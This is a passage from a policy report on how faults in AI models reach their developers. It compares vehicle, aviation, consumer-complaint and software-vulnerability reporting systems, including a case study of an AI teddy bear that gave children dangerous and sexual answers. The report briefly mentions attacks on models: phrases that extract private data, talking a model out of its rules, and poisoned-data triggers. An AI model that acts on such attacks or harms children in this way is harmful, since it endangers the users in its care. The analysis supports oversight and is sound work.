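NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields in the form used before the amendment. The current federal order refers to a single "automation feature version". California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025), which uses NHTSA's definitions, shows that little detail about the software remains.

| Information | Federal form before June 2025 | California template, December 2025 |
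|---|---|---|
| Version | Separate fields for the system, hardware and software | One field for the automation feature |
| Other companies expected to report the crash | A field for their names | No field |
| Company that supplied the software | No field | No field |
| Underlying AI model and its version | No field | No field |

The old form recorded the software version of the driving system, so it would not necessarily have identified a third-party model either. But an investigator could have seen that the software had changed while the hardware had not. On the new form, a third-party model appears only if the company's version name reveals it or the company mentions it in the written account of the crash.

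Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the version, parts of the written account, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected to these exceptions. NHTSA replied in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that federal law prevents it from giving confidential information to third parties, including state governments. A model developer that asked for the withheld details would presumably get the same answer, but it could read the rest in the files NHTSA publishes each month.

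Some crashes are never reported to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that most cars with Level 2 assistance belong to private owners and that some cannot send crash data to the manufacturer. In those cases, the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may therefore report more crashes than a competitor with worse software. Anyone using these reports to compare two foundation models would have to allow for this bias and for miles driven, which companies don't have to report.

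In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It rejected requests to include near misses because reporting them would create extra work for companies. It expects 9,574 reports and updates a year under the order, which it plans to turn into a permanent regulation. NHTSA has also asked for comments on a draft United Nations regulation for automated driving systems, partly to decide how the draft might affect future American rules.

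### Foundation models already in cars

Carmakers have mostly introduced other companies' language models through voice assistants. In January 2024 Volkswagen announced it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT to its assistant through Cerence, a supplier of car software. A report about a wrong answer would therefore have to pass from Volkswagen to Cerence before it reached OpenAI. Volkswagen gave ChatGPT no access to vehicle data and used it for questions its own assistant couldn't answer. In July 2025 Tesla began adding xAI's Grok to cars in the United States, at first without letting it control the vehicle.

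The headlight failure in the example could happen only if the model were connected more closely to the car than either company started with. If a carmaker allowed that connection and the headlights went out, the standing order would usually not apply, because it doesn't cover crashes in which a human was driving with no assistance switched on. If Level 2 assistance was on and somebody went to hospital, the carmaker would have to report the crash, but the version field would describe the assistance system, not the voice assistant.

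Companies also build foundation models for the driving itself. Wayve trains its own and sells its technology to carmakers. In January 2026 Nvidia released Alpamayo, an open model that developers can adapt for their own vehicles. Both companies are on NHTSA's list, so the reporting rules are more likely to apply to them than to a developer of general language models. But if a carmaker downloads Alpamayo, retrains it and renames it, a crash report may give only the new name, and Nvidia may never hear about the crash.

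### How a fault report reaches an aircraft's designer

An aircraft cannot enter ordinary commercial service until an aviation authority has approved its design. The approval holder, such as Airbus for an aircraft or Rolls-Royce for an engine, has legal duties for as long as it keeps the approval. EU rules on reporting safety events (Regulation 376/2014) and on aircraft design (Part 21) connect this company to later faults. Separate maintenance rules add the requirement to inform the designer.

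Suppose a mechanic at a European repair firm finds a crack in a bracket that holds part of an aircraft's flight controls.

1. The mechanic has 72 hours to report the crack, normally to the firm. Regulation 376/2014 protects staff who report honest mistakes from punishment, with exceptions such as gross negligence.
2. The firm has 72 hours after learning of the crack to report it to the aviation authority. Under the maintenance rules, it must also report it to the organisation responsible for the design. Airlines have a similar duty.
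3. If the firm identifies a safety risk, it sends the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally finishes the work within three months.
4. The design holder must have a system for collecting, investigating and analysing reports, and must look for harmful trends. If the crack could make the aircraft unsafe, it reports to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) within 72 hours, investigates the cause and proposes a repair.
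5. If other aircraft are likely to have the same unsafe condition, EASA issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or change how crews operate the aircraft. The design holder makes the instructions available to all known operators.
6. Each operator must carry out the directive by its deadline. An aircraft that misses the deadline may not fly.

The report therefore reaches the designer without the authority having to forward it, and the authority still has its own copy. Under this arrangement, NHTSA would have heard about the 2004 rupture at about the same time as Takata. EASA can also ask why a designer dismissed a report, because it knows the designer received it.

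American rules divide the work differently. Airlines and repair stations generally have 96 hours to report serious faults to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the reporting rules do not require them to send the designer a copy. The designer often hears anyway, because airlines need its help with repairs. Under section 21.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the holder of a design approval must tell the FAA about certain failures, such as a loss of flight controls or a fire caused by a system fault, within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred.

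A 2024 FAA rule on safety management brings the American system closer to the European one. An airline that identifies a hazard in its operations must notify any company that contributes to the safety of its services and, as far as the airline knows, could address it. The airline doesn't have to prove whose part was at fault, so a similar rule would suit a product maker that suspects a foundation model but can't inspect it.

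### A fast repair and a slow one

On 4 November 2010 an engine broke apart on a Qantas Airbus A380 shortly after it left Singapore. The crew landed safely with 469 people on board. Three airlines were flying A380s with the same type of Rolls-Royce engine, and within six days EASA had issued an emergency directive requiring all of them to inspect their engines. EASA acted quickly partly because an exploding engine on the world's largest airliner is much harder to dismiss than an injury in an old car. Investigators later traced the failure to a badly machined oil pipe.

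The system worked badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS, a program that could move a surface on the tail without the pilots' command. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots cut power to the motor that moved that surface. They landed safely. In the aircraft's log, they recorded incorrect speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the continuous stall warning or the switches they had used to regain control.

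Mechanics worked on the faults recorded in the log and returned the aircraft to service. It crashed the next morning, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed the incomplete log entry among the accident's contributing factors. The shop customer in the earlier example makes a similar mistake by describing the cleaning fluid but omitting the advice tool.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. In it, the FAA told crews how to respond if the nose moved down without their command, but did not mention MCAS or require a software change. The next month, the FAA estimated that about 15 fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. Boeing was still working on new software when a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

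Boeing had also known since 2017 that an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of these aircraft. It decided that the problem did not affect safety, planned to fix it in a later update, and told the FAA and airlines only after the Lion Air crash. The legal duty to analyse reports therefore did not ensure that Boeing judged them correctly. The directive reached every operator quickly, but it gave instructions for coping with the fault instead of a repair.

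### Which conditions a foundation model meets

| What aviation relies on | Aircraft | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Part numbers, serial numbers for important parts, and maintenance records | Developers name their versions, but the records of a product may omit them |
| Few designers | A small number of companies design most airliners and engines | A few companies develop the leading models, but many others modify open ones |
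| A continuing duty | The design holder must collect and analyse reports and propose repairs | No general duty to collect reports from products |
| Known users | National registers list aircraft and their owners or operators | The developer may know only its direct customers |
| A binding repair | The authority can ground an aircraft until the operator complies | The developer can replace a model it hosts, but not copies that others have downloaded |

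Foundation models come closest to meeting the condition that there are few designers. If most products in a sector use models from five companies, a regulator needs only five contacts to cover those products. Identifying which company's model a product uses mainly requires record-keeping.

The largest gap for AI is the lack of a continuing duty, since Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers only incidents that the developer already knows about. Launching a newer model doesn't end an aircraft designer's responsibility for an old one that airlines still fly. If the designer gives up its approval or goes out of business and nobody takes over, European aircraft of that type lose their standard airworthiness certificates and can fly only under special conditions. AI developers retire models after a few years or less, and a downloaded copy can remain in use with nobody responsible for fixing it.

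Copying aviation's rules in full would be expensive. An airliner costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and trained staff inspect it constantly. Engineers can also examine a cracked bracket after the fact, while the text that led to a language model's wrong answer may not have been kept. A 72-hour duty to report every suspected error would be as impractical here as for the bank's chatbot. A duty limited to serious harm, or to errors that a product maker had reproduced, would be closer to what airlines and repair firms do.

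A developer can correct a hosted model without waiting for thousands of mechanics to make repairs, but the correction can itself cause failures. An airline repairs an aircraft by following instructions that the designer wrote for that type and the aviation authority approved. The developer of a language model may not know that a customer uses the model in a hospital triage device, in which case it can't test the corrected model in that device before the hospital starts using it.

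## Consumer protection: complaints forwarded to the company named

Aircraft have an approved designer with a lasting duty to collect fault reports, but toys and shopping assistants don't. American consumers can complain to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about dangerous household goods, to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about banks and lenders, and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about fraud and deceptive business practices. The CPSC and the CFPB forward complaints to the company the customer named, which is usually the brand they bought.

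### Where a complaint goes

| Agency | Who receives the complaint | Does the company have to reply? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | The manufacturer or brand owner named in it, within five business days where practicable | No, but it may comment | The report and, if the company agrees, its comment |
| CFPB | The financial company named in it | Yes, usually within 15 days | The company, the product, the issue and the type of reply, plus the customer's own account if the customer agrees |
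| FTC | Law enforcement agencies with access to its database | No, because it doesn't receive the complaint | Statistics |

Anyone can report a dangerous product through the CPSC's website, SaferProducts.gov. According to CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency checks that the report contains the minimum required information, sends it to the manufacturer and publishes it ten business days later. The public therefore sees it about three weeks after the customer wrote it.

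Only the manufacturer that received the report may comment on it. A model developer that came across a report about a toy using its model could not add a note explaining that the fault was in the model and that the developer had fixed it. The product details that CPSC rules list for checking include the serial or model number, date code, colour and size, none of which identifies an AI model.

In the example of the missing "not", the shop customer names the cleaning fluid in the report. The CPSC would send the report to the fluid's maker, which could truthfully comment that its label warns against mixing the fluid with bleach. Naming the advice tool might not help either. The law covers articles for consumers' use and their component parts. A model inside a toy arguably counts, but it is doubtful that software on a shop's website is an article.

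Companies have their own duty to report to the CPSC. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) explains that a company must report a possible serious hazard within 24 hours of obtaining the information. If it isn't sure the information is reportable, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten business days. It has to report even if it can't identify a defect or a cause, so a toy maker can't wait until it knows whether its own software or a rented model was at fault. These reports might tell a developer more than a customer's complaint would, but CPSC rules keep them confidential unless an exception applies, such as the manufacturer's consent.

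The CFPB puts more pressure on the company. A bank usually has 15 days to reply, or up to 60 if it needs longer, and the CFPB publishes whether it replied on time. In the example, the public database would show that the bank closed the complaint with monetary relief, but the bank would not have to look for the cause. Bank supervisors may ask about suppliers, but the complaint itself goes no further than the bank.

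The FTC does not forward complaints to the companies named in them. Its database, Consumer Sentinel, received about 6.5 million reports in 2024. Many were about scams, and investigators don't want to warn a scammer that a victim has complained. Federal, state and local agencies can search the database when they build a case.

In 2025, President Trump removed three CPSC commissioners and two FTC commissioners, and the CFPB's acting leadership tried to dismiss most of its staff, which the employees' union fought in court. By that autumn the CPSC had only one commissioner, its acting chairman, Peter Feldman. An agency with a small staff can keep forwarding complaints to the companies named in them, but it needs analysts to notice that complaints about several brands have a common cause.

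For most products, it is reasonable to forward a complaint only to the company that owns the brand, because the customer knows the brand and the law holds its owner responsible. If an agency sent every complaint to every company that might have supplied a part, it would spread unproven claims and sometimes personal details. A kettle maker with a faulty thermostat will contact the supplier anyway to get its money back. But a toy maker that rents an AI model on standard terms has less to gain from contacting the developer and may have something to lose.

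### A teddy bear with a choice of models

Kumma is a talking teddy bear that the Singapore-based company FoloToy sells for $99. In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published annual reports on dangerous toys for 40 years, bought Kumma and three other AI toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. One toy could not hold an internet connection. The testers asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, both in short exchanges and in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

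Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model on FoloToy's website. With GPT-4o, it told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In long conversations, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the tester had not mentioned. When the testers switched to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to light a match. The toys didn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the results don't show how often the bear would give these answers.

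Some of the evidence points to a product fault, suggesting that FoloToy had added too few safeguards of its own. Its bear, Kumma, gave dangerous information with models from two developers. A stuffed rocket from another company, Curio, refused most of the questions about dangerous objects, although Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. But the model may have contributed too. Kumma gave its most explicit answers in long conversations, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in such conversations.

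Readers of PIRG's findings soon confused which model had given which answer. The California State Senate (2026) published a senator's letter to OpenAI and the toy company Mattel about a bear that used an OpenAI model, discussed sex and described how to light a match. PIRG had got the match instructions from Mistral's model. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, attributes the advice on finding knives and pills to Mistral, though PIRG reported it for GPT-4o. Anyone forwarding the findings based on these accounts would have sent some of them to the wrong developer. To prevent this, investigators would have needed a record of the model behind each answer. A "GPT-4o" label on the box would not have been enough, because the owner could change the model.

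### How OpenAI found out

Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those companies to keep minors safe. It also told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations of its policies and gives companies tools to detect harmful content.

PIRG, a consumer group, published its findings on 13 November 2025. The next day, OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies, according to Futurism, a technology news site. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit. PIRG's publicity had brought the problem to OpenAI's attention without a regulator passing anything on.

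If PIRG had sent its findings only to the CPSC on 13 November, and the agency had accepted that advice on lighting matches created a risk of injury, it would have forwarded the report to FoloToy by about 20 November and published it around 5 December. OpenAI would have had to hear from FoloToy or find the report in the database. The sexual conversations might not have qualified, because the database covers only injury, illness and death, or the risk of them.

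The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. Its *AI Toys Expose Children to Inappropriate and Dangerous Content* (2025) classes the toys as a hazard rather than an incident, because the press had reported no actual harm. A rule that required companies to forward only incidents would not have covered Kumma, even though the tests gave the developer specific examples before any child was known to have been hurt.

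American politicians mostly questioned the toy companies. In February 2026 two senators sent FoloToy a letter asking why its safeguards had failed (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). The following month, two others urged the FTC to investigate Mattel and other toy companies (Office of Senator Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). One exception was the Californian senator's letter, which also went to OpenAI.

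### What the suspension achieved

FoloToy resumed sales on Monday 24 November, after what it called a full week of review. It is unclear which model the bear then used. Landymore found that FoloToy's web portal offered two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, while Gizmodo found the words "powered by GPT-4o" on the company's website. The news agency AFP reported that FoloToy's site mentioned Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance (eNCA, *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*).

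When PIRG tested the bear again in December, the toy no longer taught children how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. An outsider could not tell whether FoloToy had fixed this with a new model, a new supplier or better filters.

In March 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests that the claim might be false, or that FoloToy may have opened an account under another name or may be using one of OpenAI's openly published models.

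Opening another account would probably have been easy. When PIRG's researchers signed up as developers, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked whether the planned product was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms in less than 15 minutes each.

These light checks also make it harder to act on an incident report. A developer that doesn't know which of its customers make toys can't warn the other toy makers when one toy fails. It may not even know whether a particular toy uses its model. In December 2025, OpenAI was investigating whether another toy maker, Alilo, was using its service.

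Suspending FoloToy quickly stopped OpenAI's models from powering an unsafe toy. But other product makers may conclude that they could lose access to a model by telling its developer about a failure, and they might keep quiet or change suppliers instead. A developer could reduce this risk by promising to treat customers more leniently if they report their own failures, much as European aviation rules protect staff who report honest mistakes.

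### Retailers and a toy without a known maker

PIRG's 2026 tests found similar problems in AI toys for the second year in a row, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents*. This time, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew products that PIRG had flagged, according to Belsky (2026) in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. By 2 December, Amazon had removed most AI toys aimed at children, according to the campaign group Fairplay.

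Amazon now requires brands to get its approval before they sell AI toys (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Model developers lack a list of toy makers, and Amazon could build one by asking every applicant which model its toy uses. The list would need regular updates because an AI toy can change after it is sold. *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) warns that a bear bought in November may be different by February.

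Some toys can't be traced to a maker. In November 2026 the BBC reported on a £75 plush toy sold in Britain as My Baby Bunny. When a reporter asked it to define the word "sexual", it apparently misheard her and told her to call the emergency services and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, industry insiders and several possible makers, but could not find out who made it (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*).

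The toy shares the name Doubao with ByteDance's chatbot, but that doesn't prove which model the toy runs. The error could have come from the speech recognition, the toy's instructions or the model. A system like the CPSC's could not forward the complaint to anyone, because there is no manufacturer to contact.

### Safety Gate in the European Union

National authorities in the EU use Safety Gate to warn each other about dangerous toys and other non-food products. When an authority acts against a product, it issues an alert that describes the product, the danger and the action taken, so authorities in other countries can look for the same product. Since December 2024, manufacturers have also had to report accidents that their products cause, using a website linked to Safety Gate. Importers and distributors that learn of an accident must tell the manufacturer.

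These rules get information to the manufacturer, but they do not require the manufacturer to inform the supplier of a faulty component. An alert about a talking toy bear would help inspectors across the EU find that bear. Unless the alert named the AI model, it would not help them find another company's talking rabbit with the same fault.

New EU toy rules may lead to more alerts about what toys say. Stan notes that the rules require makers to assess mental health risks from connected toys, though makers don't have to comply until August 2030.

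### When the developer sells the chatbot itself

When someone complains about ChatGPT, the company named in the complaint is the one that can retrain the model, so the FTC can question the developer about its own product. In September 2025, the agency ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers.

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, have also sued OpenAI directly. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific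 protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

A developer can learn from a lawsuit what a user did after reading an answer, which its logs don't record. An attorney general can collect complaints from many residents and demand documents from a company before suing. The court filing may then describe several users' experiences together, which makes a common cause easier to spot than in separate reports.

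Other people get much less of this information. The complaint that opens a case is usually public, but it gives only one side's account. In discovery, the next stage, each side has to hand over relevant documents, which may include test results, internal warnings and chat logs. The opposing lawyers see these documents first, and court orders often bar the lawyers from sharing confidential material. Regulators outside the case and companies that build on the same model may have to wait for later filings or a trial, and a settlement can end the case before either happens.

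Even a quickly filed lawsuit is slow compared with incident reporting. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after consulting ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI that August. Evidence of what a company knew takes longer to emerge. In January 2026, about 20 months after the release of GPT-4o, Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) claimed that the group's lawsuits had revealed that OpenAI knew from the beginning the model was particularly dangerous. The accusation came from one side in the litigation, and no court had ruled on it.

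GPT-4o was also Kumma's default model. Internal evidence about GPT-4o's safety would have been useful to a toy maker choosing a model in 2025, but less useful after lawyers had spent months obtaining it. Evidence about ChatGPT may also not apply fully to a toy, because ChatGPT has its own instructions and safeguards, and OpenAI has offered several versions of GPT-4o.

A suit against a product maker can still involve the model's developer. A toy company facing a claim can blame the developer and try to make it pay part of the damages, so the toy company has a financial reason to investigate the model. Lawyers on either side can also ask the court to order the developer to produce its records. But by then the developer may have retired the model and deleted the logs, leaving the toy company with the only record of what the child heard.

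## Software flaws: the duty to tell the maker of a component

OpenAI learned of the teddy bear's answers because a consumer group asked it for comment. For decades, people who find security flaws in software have had a regular procedure for telling the maker of the faulty code. From December 2027, an EU law will require many manufacturers to tell the maker of a component they use when they find a security flaw in it.

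### How a flaw report reaches the maintainer

In what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw privately tells the maintainer (the company or volunteers who look after the code) and explains how to reproduce it. They usually agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes the details while the maintainer writes a fix. They then announce the flaw and the fix together, so users can update before most attackers know about it.

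When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinating body can contact them all during the embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the oldest such bodies, runs an online platform where the finder and the affected companies can work on a case together.

They also need a common name for the flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the US government funds, gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier such as CVE-2021-44228. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let approved software companies, researchers and coordinators assign these identifiers, and require a single identifier for all products that are vulnerable because they share the same code. If four companies announce that their products have the same CVE, readers can tell that the cases are connected, which they couldn't from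 the four reports about the missing "not".

If a software company in the programme learns of a flaw in a component it uses, and the component's supplier is also a member, the company must notify the supplier and let it assign the identifier. If the supplier isn't a member, the company should make a reasonable effort to notify it before assigning the identifier itself. But the programme is voluntary, and the heaviest penalty for ignoring its rules is losing the right to assign identifiers.

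### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free software library that programs written in Java use to record events, such as a failed login or a message from a user. In 2021 it had a feature that almost nobody needed. If the recorded text contained a certain kind of command with an internet address, Log4j contacted that address and could download and run code from it. So an attacker could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to record one line of text. On some Minecraft game servers, an attacker could do this by typing the line into the chat.

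An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Apache's volunteers began preparing a fix in private. On 9 December the details became public, and attackers started using them widely before most users could update. The first fix was incomplete, and Apache had to release several more that month.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* notes that developers had built Log4j into millions of systems. Many of them had never chosen Log4j but had used another library that contained it, and some companies had bought finished products without knowing what was inside. Apache could repair Log4j, but it had no list of the products that contained it. A model developer may similarly know only its direct customers.

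According to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure*, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that responded best knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act on that knowledge. Few organisations could do this quickly enough.

A software bill of materials makes the search easier. It lists the components in a product, ideally with their versions, in a machine-readable format. A hospital with such lists for all its software could have searched them for Log4j on 10 December instead of writing to every supplier. These lists can also include AI models.

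A list can still miss components or describe them in ways that are hard to match. Huehn notes in *CRA for Manufacturers* that the EU's new rules require manufacturers to list at least the "top-level dependencies", the components that a product uses directly. A list that went no further could leave out a copy of Log4j inside another library. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. Olandt recommended recording a standard package address for each component so that a computer can match them.

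The Log4j case also produced a dispute over who should be told of a flaw first. Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache, which could repair the code. The Chinese government told the review board that Alibaba reported it to the industry ministry on 13 December, 19 days after Apache heard of it, according to CBS News. China reportedly penalised Alibaba for not telling the ministry sooner.

### Two reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act

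The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make both kinds of report. It covers "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from operating systems to talking toys. Under Article 13(6), as reproduced in Cyberday's *Article 13.6*, a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component must report it to "the person or entity manufacturing or maintaining the component". The duty covers open-source components, which are often the work of volunteers.

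The manufacturer must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product. If it writes a fix for the component, it has to share the relevant code or documentation with the component's maker. The maker of the triage device only worked around the missing "not". A manufacturer that did the same with a security flaw in a component would break the law unless it told the component's maker.

Article 14 contains the separate duty to report to authorities, which the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page describes.

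| | Article 13(6) | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The component's maker or maintainer | A national cybersecurity team and, normally, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
| What triggers it | The manufacturer identifies a vulnerability in a component | Somebody is exploiting a vulnerability in the product, or a severe incident affects its security |
| Deadline | "Upon identifying" the vulnerability, with no fixed number of hours | Early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours |
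| Start date | 11 December 2027 | 11 September 2026 |
| Products sold before December 2027 | Only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards | Covered |

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that most of the Act's obligations don't apply until the later date. As of December 2026, a manufacturer may therefore have to tell the authorities about a flaw that attackers are using, but the Act doesn't yet require it to tell the maker of the faulty component.

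The two duties will still have different triggers after 2027. Sorena's summary of the Commission's FAQ gives the example of a component with a flaw that nobody can exploit in the finished product. The manufacturer does not have to report the flaw under Article 14, but it must still tell the component's maker. Telling the maker is useful because the same flaw may be dangerous in another company's product. If attackers are exploiting the flaw, the manufacturer must both report it under Article 14 and tell the component's maker, which may also have to notify the authorities.

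Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer complaint or a media report can start the Article 14 reporting period. The Article 13(6) duty to tell a component's maker, however, applies only once the manufacturer has identified the vulnerability and the component it is in. A company that never finds the cause therefore has nothing to report to the component's maker, as is also the case under the international standard for medical device makers.

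### Is an AI model a component?

The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024). A model that a toy company downloads and stores inside a talking bear fits this definition well. If the company finds a vulnerability in the model, it should have to tell whoever makes or maintains it. If a software firm retrained the model and sold it to the toy company, the report would probably go to that firm. The firm would have to tell the original developer only if it traced the flaw to the original model and was a manufacturer under the Act.

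The duty is less clear for most talking toys, which send the child's words to a model on somebody else's computers. The Act covers some remote software as part of the product. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide, this includes remote components without which the product would stop working. A talking toy can't talk without its model, so the hosted model seems to meet that condition. But the Act's definition of remote data processing also requires that the product's manufacturer designed the software or was responsible for its design, and a toy company that rents a general-purpose model on standard terms has done neither.

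The toy company could argue that the model is an outside service, not a component "integrated in the product". An authority could answer that the developer sells access so that companies can integrate the model, and that the risk to the child is the same wherever the model runs. If the toy company's reading prevailed, Article 13(6) would be of little use for most current foundation models.

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that, under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, software that people only use remotely, such as a tool on a website, is not a product. The Act would therefore not cover the bank's chatbot or the shop's advice tool if customers reach them through a browser. It also excludes medical devices and cars that come under their own EU safety laws, so it doesn't cover the triage device or the car's voice assistant. The Act is the closest EU law to a general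 duty to tell the maker of a component, but it may cover none of the four products in the example.

### Is a wrong answer a vulnerability?

Even if the model is a component, the manufacturer has to report only vulnerabilities. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*. The CVE programme's definition similarly covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and behaviour that allows a breach of a security policy.

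If a stranger can make the bear repeat a child's earlier conversations by giving it a certain phrase, the bear has a vulnerability, because the stranger gets private information. If the bear tells a child where to find matches, the answer is dangerous, but nobody has broken into anything. The law treats these two faults differently, even though parents might worry more about the second.

The same fault in a model, such as missing the word "not", can be a vulnerability in the bank's product and an ordinary error in the hospital's. If the bank lets its chatbot approve transfers, it might include the instruction "Do not approve transfers above €1,000 without a second code." If the model drops the "not", a thief with a stolen password could exploit the error to empty an account. When the hospital's triage device misreads a patient, there is no attacker and no security policy to break. EU law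 defines cyber threats broadly enough to include harmful events as well as attacks, so a lawyer might argue that the Act covers the hospital's case, but "exploited" doesn't naturally describe what happens when a patient reports chest pain.

The CVE programme does not allow its members to refuse a flaw an identifier just because the product uses AI, but its board heard in October 2025 that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). A working group was drafting guidance on which AI flaws should get identifiers.

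NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a stronger case against identifiers for models. NVIDIA, which develops models as well as chips, argues that CVEs exist to track separate, fixable weaknesses, while most attacks on models exploit statistical behaviour that all models share. It compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, and places the fault in the application that let the query through. It allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately trained on poisoned data so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour.

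This argument is persuasive for weaknesses that every model has. A product maker would learn very little from an identifier that meant "users can sometimes talk this model out of its rules". The argument is less persuasive for an error that appeared with one update. NVIDIA proposes asking whether a problem is specific to one model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it. The missing "not" meets that condition. But NVIDIA also asks whether the model has violated a security property. In three of the four products it hasn't, so the error would fail the test even though an identifier would be useful.

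Companies' own reporting policies also favor security problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for disclosing flaws. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope in 90% of cases, compared with 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination (confident false statements). A product maker that reported a missing "not" might well be using a form meant for something else. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers for its own products, but its policy covers technical flaws that could compromise its systems, software or data.

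### A proposal for flaws of every kind

In March 2025, 34 researchers in machine learning, law, security and policy proposed a disclosure system for general-purpose AI that would not depend on the definition of a vulnerability. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the proposal's three main parts.

The researchers proposed a standard report that identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. The report also states which of the developer's policies the flaw violates and includes tags to help the recipient judge its urgency. For flaws in a model's output, they recommended including how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Sector forms for devices, cars and bank failures don't normally have a field for this figure.

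The proposal would also protect researchers. Developers' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a researcher who sends a model thousands of test questions could arguably be doing both. Developers would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow published rules. They would also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards for some safety and security flaws.

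The last part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to everyone who might have to act, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would see the reports after a delay. The researchers consider the center necessary because many flaws are transferable, meaning a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

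*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the centre could use tags to route reports. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, while a government agency subscribed to all reports tagged as affecting cybersecurity. This would be simple to run, but a report about a triage device would reach the right developer only if somebody knew which tag to use. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that it is hard to list everyone who needs a warning, because companies often build models into products without the public knowing.

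### What researchers have built since

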